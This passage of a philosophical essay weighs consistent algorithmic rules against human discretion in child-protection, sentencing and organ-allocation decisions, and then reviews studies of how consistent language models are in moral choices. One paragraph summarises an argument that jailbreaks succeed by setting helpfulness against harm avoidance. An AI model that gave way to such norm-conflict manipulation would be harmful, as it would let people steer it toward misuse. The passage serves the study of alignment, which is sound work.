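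Kahneman and his co-authors accept this limit. Prospect's *Signal failure* quotes their statement that "The error equation does not apply to evaluative judgments". The reviewer finds this baffling, because judges make evaluative judgements when they choose sentences, and sentencing is one of the book's main examples. The reviewer still thinks it would be right to call widely varying sentences unfair.

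The book also recommends ways to reduce noise without machines, such as combining several people's independent judgements. If the office drew four officers at random from a large staff with the same spread and averaged their answers about visits, noise squared would fall from 8 to 2. Choices between care and home can't be averaged, so the office would need a vote. Suppose 80 percent of officers would remove a certain child. A random panel of three, voting by majority, would remove her about 90 percent of the time, so its decisions would vary less than a single officer's. But if the staff are evenly divided, the panel's decision is as unpredictable as a single officer's, and a bigger panel does not help. Panels therefore reduce variation least when officers are most divided, while a fixed rule removes the variation even then by always taking the same side.

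### Whether a difference needs a reason

If there is no right answer, the case for consistency has to rest on fairness. In *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022), Sunstein claims that algorithms prevent unequal treatment and reduce errors by eliminating noise. Preventing unequal treatment might still be a benefit even if there are no errors to reduce. Suppose two families have the same circumstances and the office takes a child from only one of them. The office has used public power against that family, so it seems to owe them a better reason for the difference than which officer was on duty.

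A defender of discretion can say that each family is owed a well-reasoned decision about its own child, and that both families got one. Price's reasons for leaving one child at home do not weaken Hughes's reasons for removing the other. This argument is hard to accept in simpler cases. If a city fines one shopkeeper £100 and her neighbour £500 for the same offence, the neighbour has a complaint even if any fine up to £500 would have been reasonable.

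But the city could answer the complaint by fining both shopkeepers £500, which would not help the neighbour. Similarly, the office could treat the two families equally by removing the second child too. This would be perverse, so the first family must want more than equality. The argument works best when the office is choosing a procedure for the future and can avoid the inequality without making anyone's decision worse. An open value conflict seems to be such a case, because neither answer is a mistake.

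Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, two philosophers of law and technology, doubt that treating like cases alike matters in itself. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), they imagine a manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces. This is foolish, but they do not think it wrongs the other applicants, because she has no duty to them to pursue her own aims efficiently. They cite the legal scholar Peter Westen, who argued, much as Nancy Gertner did about sentencing, that people are alike only in relation to some purpose. If a factory hires one of two equally good workers and rejects the other, it could have chosen better, but Creel and Hellman do not think this wrongs anyone.

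Creel and Hellman mainly discuss jobs and loans. They think their argument extends further, but it fits a public office badly. The manager is free to have eccentric tastes, but Hughes decides on behalf of the public and has duties to the families. Creel and Hellman allow that other rights can make arbitrariness matter, and a family's right not to be broken up by the state without good reason is probably one of them.

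Westen's point is a greater difficulty for the scoring rule. Two girls with the same risk of injury, one of whom is much closer to her mother, are alike if the purpose is to keep children safe, but not if it is to preserve families. Whether the office should treat them alike depends on how much each purpose counts, which is the value conflict it has to settle. A rule that gives both girls a score of 16 already builds in an answer to that conflict, so its defenders cannot always call it neutral on the ground that it merely treats like cases alike.

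The argument from equal treatment still holds against this objection when two people reach different decisions about the same case. Hughes and Price disagreed about the same girl, so a difference between cases can't explain their disagreement. The mother can say that her daughter would be at home if Price had been on duty, even though nothing about her family would have been different.

### Making a trade-off visible

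In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Sunstein gave another reason to use algorithms. It is hard to prove why a person made a decision, and even that person may not know. An algorithm's designers have to specify what it predicts and which data it uses, so others can vary these choices and test how the results change. Kleinberg and his co-authors thought this could expose discrimination and trade-offs between values, provided the law requires organisations to keep the necessary records.

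A separate study of bail by Kleinberg and other colleagues made such a comparison. Blog of the APA's *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023) reports that the strictest judges did not reserve their strictness for the riskiest defendants. With the algorithm's ranking, they could have prevented as much crime while jailing only 48.2 percent as many people. Because fewer people would be jailed with no increase in crime, nobody has to choose between liberty and safety until such improvements run out.

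Suppose the director of the child-protection office tests two thresholds on last year's referrals. With a threshold of 15, the office removes 60 children, of whom 35 would have been seriously injured at home and 25 would have been safe, and 10 of the children it leaves at home are seriously injured. With a threshold of 13, it removes 90 children, of whom 42 would have been seriously injured and 48 would have been safe, and only 3 of the children it leaves at home are seriously injured. Lowering the threshold would protect 7 more children and needlessly separate 23 more families.

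The director could not learn this from Hughes, because nobody can make Hughes decide last year's files again while caring slightly less about safety. Councillors and parents can argue about whether 7 children are worth 23 families, but only if the office publishes the figures. SCHUFA's scoring method also contained definite weights, which the company kept secret. The office's figures are less certain than they look, since nobody can observe what would have happened at home to a child who went into care.

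Better figures do not determine which threshold to choose. When The Regulatory Review asked how to decide between different kinds of error, Sunstein gave two examples. An algorithm that gives benefits to 1,000,000 deserving people and three undeserving ones may be acceptable, but one that gives them to ten deserving people and 1,000,000 undeserving ones is not. Almost everyone would agree about both. The director's choice falls between these extremes, where two people who accept all the figures can still disagree.

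### When everyone uses the same rule

Creel and Hellman think arbitrary decisions become a moral problem when the same arbitrary rule decides many people's chances everywhere. They note that more than a third of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, used the same product, HireVue, to screen job applicants. An applicant whom one eccentric manager rejects can apply elsewhere, but if a widely used program wrongly rejects her, she may get the same result wherever she applies.

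Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20 percent of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a particular qualified applicant is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same program, with the same 20 percent error rate, the chance is one in five. Qualified applicants get two wrong rejections on average either way, but with the shared program, all the wrong rejections fall on the same fifth of them.

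Human deciders are seldom as independent as this. In a town where most employers refused to hire black workers, ten managers could all turn down the same man without sharing any software. The example also leaves out people who are wrongly accepted. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly accept 20 percent of applicants who cannot repay. If their mistakes are independent, 89 percent of these applicants will get a loan from at least one lender, compared with 20 percent if the lenders share a rule. Most people would want every airline to reject the same unsafe pilots.

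Researchers call the spread of one algorithm, or of several very similar ones, algorithmic monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that two competing firms can both make worse choices by sharing an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than either firm's own judgement. One reason is that a second firm using the same ranking learns nothing new about the candidates, while a firm judging independently can find a good one whom the first firm missed.

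Using different suppliers may not solve the problem, because their programs can learn from the same data. Creel and Hellman mention medical systems whose training data came mostly from California, Massachusetts and New York. Such systems may all fail with the same patients elsewhere. Connor Toups, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues tested for this in *Ecosystem-Level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning* (2023), using commercial systems for text, images and speech. They found that some people got a wrong result from every available system. When one system improved, it mainly helped people whom another system already classified correctly.

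The arithmetic about employers applies to the parents' appeal, though not directly to the first decision, because they cannot apply to nine other child-protection offices. If the first decision is wrong 20 percent of the time and an independent reviewer is also wrong 20 percent of the time, both will be wrong in 4 percent of cases. If the reviewer runs the same program on the same data, the figure stays at 20 percent. A uniform rule therefore makes it more important for the office to have a different way of checking its decisions.

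### Spreading one ranking of values

A shared rule can also spread a view about which values matter most. If every county bought the same scoring tool and used the same threshold, a family's treatment would no longer depend on its county. But every county would then apply the same answer to a question on which reasonable people disagree. If that answer gave too little weight to family life, it would do so everywhere, and people could not see how children fared in a county that used a different answer.

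Lehrer (2025), in *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System*, makes a similar argument about AI in general. He points out that professions have different and sometimes conflicting duties. For example, medical ethics requires a doctor to confess an error, while the doctor's lawyer must tell him to keep quiet. Lehrer fears that if every AI system had the same moral code, a flaw in it would affect all of them at once, so he wants general-purpose systems to develop different moral outlooks within the law.

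This is an opinion piece, and it gives little support to discretion in the invented office. Lehrer makes an exception for systems that do dangerous specialised work, such as surgery, which he thinks should follow strict professional codes. That exception seems to cover child protection too. Differences between chatbots are also easier to justify than differences between Hughes and Price, because a user who dislikes one chatbot can choose another.

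Differences between counties may be easier to justify too. If one county sets its threshold at 13 and the next at 15, two families a mile apart can get different decisions for reasons unrelated to their children. But each county's voters can question and replace the people who chose the threshold, whereas nobody elected Hughes to put safety first. Families near a county border would still have a complaint, but letting each county set its own rule and apply it uniformly would give families some protection from an officer's temperament without imposing one ranking of values on the whole country.

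Another suggestion is to let the public choose the ranking and then build it into every system. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, reply that someone still has to make a moral choice about whose views count, how to ask for them, and how to combine them. Suppose five people say that a mother should visit her child 3, 3, 3, 11 and 15 times a month. The average is 7, although nobody chose it. The middle answer is 3, which is also what the majority chose. The average gives more influence to people with extreme views, while the middle answer ignores how far away 11 and 15 are. We can't tell from the answers alone which method is fairer.

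### Drawing lots

Some philosophers think a decision made by chance can be fair without being uniform. In *Fairness* (1990), John Broome distinguished claims, which people are owed, from other reasons for giving them something. He argued that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If two people have equal claims to one kidney, a hospital cannot divide it, but it can give each an equal chance of receiving it, which Broome thought partly satisfies both claims. He accepted that fairness can be outweighed, for example when one patient would benefit far more than the other.

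Shomik Jain, Creel and Ashia Wilson applied this to machine learning in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024). If a program always gives a scarce good to the people with the highest scores, those just below the cutoff get nothing, although their claims may be almost as strong. Their scores may also be lower only because the predictions are imprecise. Jain and his co-authors therefore recommend giving people chances that reflect the strength of their claims.

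Of the two lung patients, Leo had 35.0 points and Nora had 34.2, so the present rule gives him the lungs and leaves her waiting. If their chances were in proportion to their points, Nora would have a 49 percent chance and Leo 51 percent, which seems to better reflect how close they are. However, their scores include points for efficient transport, which doesn't give either patient a stronger claim to the lungs. A proportional lottery would also give a patient with 20 points a one in three chance against someone with 40, so it would sometimes send lungs to a person with a much weaker case. A hospital could avoid this by drawing lots only when the scores are very close, but it would then have to defend its definition of "very close".

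Creel and Hellman propose a different use of chance. Several programs can be equally accurate overall but make mistakes about different people. In their example, one program finds nine of the ten best applicants and misses Juan, while another finds nine and misses Alice. An employer could pick a program at random for each decision, so that neither Juan nor Alice would lose every opportunity and anyone selected would still have been selected for a reason.

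The child-protection office could do something similar with values. Ruth Chang's critics had suggested a range of defensible weights on safety instead of one number, and the office could draw a weight from that range for each child. This would remove the influence of the officers' moods and prejudices but deliberately keep the variation. Some children like the girl would go into care and others would stay at home, just as they do when Hughes and Price divide the files.

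A defender of discretion can go further and argue that the staff rota was already a fair lottery. If the office assigns files at random, every family has the same chance of getting Price. Sunstein describes asylum decisions as noise if they depend on which judge hears the case, whereas Broome's theory might seem to make them fair. However, Broome's lotteries are for things that cannot go to everyone with an equal claim. There is only one pair of lungs for Nora and Leo, but the office could leave two similar children both at home, so it does not need to make them compete for a chance. A family in front of Hughes is also told that she decided its case on the merits, not that it lost a draw.

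Lotteries therefore seem more suitable for organs, jobs and school places than for foster care. Even in those cases, people have to be able to check that the draw was honest, because an official who can secretly repeat it until the name they want comes up has more arbitrary power than Hughes had.

### Whether language models are consistent

The argument from equal treatment depends on a machine giving the same answer every time, which Sunstein says algorithms do. A printed points table does too, as long as the people who fill it in record the facts in the same way. *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society* (2023) objects that measurement errors can bring noise back, and that some systems are not deterministic, so the same input can produce different outputs. Language models are usually not deterministic, because they choose each word partly at random.

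Language models nevertheless vary surprisingly little in their moral choices when asked the same question repeatedly. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave models 14 choices between two patients who needed the same kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Each model answered the whole set 60 times. Human participants in an earlier study had faced the same choices, and 17.3 percent of their answers went against the majority's choice. For the eight models in this comparison, the figure was between 0.2 and 6.2 percent.

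Someone who wants equal treatment may welcome this result, but the models were not all consistent in the same direction. When the patients differed only in their number of dependents, most people favoured the one with more, as did GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer. A hospital that changed its supplier could therefore reverse its policy on patients with dependents without anybody deciding to.

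Consistent answers can also hide disagreement. Suppose 60 percent of people would give a kidney to a young patient who drinks and 40 percent to an older one who does not. If different doctors made such choices and were divided in the same way, the older patients would get four kidneys in ten. A model that always sides with the majority would give them none. Creel and Hellman worry about this pattern of exclusion, although here it comes from a value judgement and not from misclassifying patients.

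Dickerson and colleagues also let the models express indecision, for instance by choosing a coin flip. People used such options much more often than the models did. Further training on a small number of human decisions made the models use them more often, but still not in the same cases as people. If an office relied on these models to return hard choices to its officers, the models would return too few. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

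The models did worse when researchers changed the wording of a question. In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several models with American participants. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Unlike people, most of them also tended to answer "no" however the question was put. Such a model might answer "no" both when Hughes asks whether the office should take the girl into care and when Price asks whether it should leave her at home. Cheung and her co-authors found the same biases with everyday dilemmas from an internet forum, and traced them to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

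A model may give the same answer to the same words 60 times, then change its answer when someone describes the same choice differently. Consistency across descriptions matters more to families, since no two caseworkers describe a household in the same words. An office could use a standard form, but this would leave out anything the form has no box for. It could also ask the model every question in both directions and send the file to an officer if the answers conflict. This would catch some unreliable answers, but the office could not assume that the remaining answers were right.

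People can also exploit a model's trouble with conflicting norms. Millière (2025) argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that most successful attempts to make models misbehave set one norm, such as being helpful, against another, such as avoiding harm. He thinks they work because training gives models shallow habits of following norms but not the ability to reason about which should take priority when they conflict.

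Models can nevertheless be unaffected by some influences that sway people. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran found that a sympathetic defendant swayed federal judges but not GPT-4o, which they described as a formalist judge. They could not make the model act more like the judges by changing its instructions. Law students in the original experiment had behaved more like the model, following precedent rather than sympathy. People who regard the judges' sympathy as noise will prefer the model, while those who think experienced judges have learned when strict law is too harsh will suspect that the model, like the students, is missing something. The experiment cannot settle this disagreement because it had no agreed measure of a just decision.

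Newer models also seem to have rather similar values. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. It scored what the agents did in 4,335 tasks built so that two values conflicted. Models from ten families tended to rank the values in a similar order. On one list of everyday values, family loyalty was among the top two for ten of the 14 models, and privacy was among the bottom two for all of them.

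Monoculture is therefore a concern even when offices buy from different companies. A family that wanted to keep its affairs private might do badly with all 14 models. But another language model did the scoring, and the tasks were artificial, so the rankings may not predict what the models would do with a real child-protection file. Dong and colleagues also found that the same model's priorities changed with the software connecting it to its tools, and changed even more when they added written instructions to steer it. Two offices with the same model could treat similar families differently because of a technical choice that neither office thought of as moral.

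Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says in the constitution it published for its models in January 2026 that it generally prefers to develop good judgement in Claude over giving it strict rules. It keeps firm rules for a few matters, such as help with weapons capable of mass casualties, and says that rules make most sense where mistakes would be very serious, where judgement may be unreliable, or where flexibility would encourage manipulation.

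These are roughly the reasons people give for limiting officials' discretion, but Claude's position differs from Hughes's in an important way. Anthropic points out that every copy of a model has the same learned parameters, so the copies' choices are highly correlated and a consistent mistake is repeated many times. It also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a particular message and ask which response would be the best policy for all of them. If Hughes uses her judgement about the girl, Price may still judge the next case differently, whereas a widely used model's judgement can work much like a rule, but without a written version for the parents to challenge.
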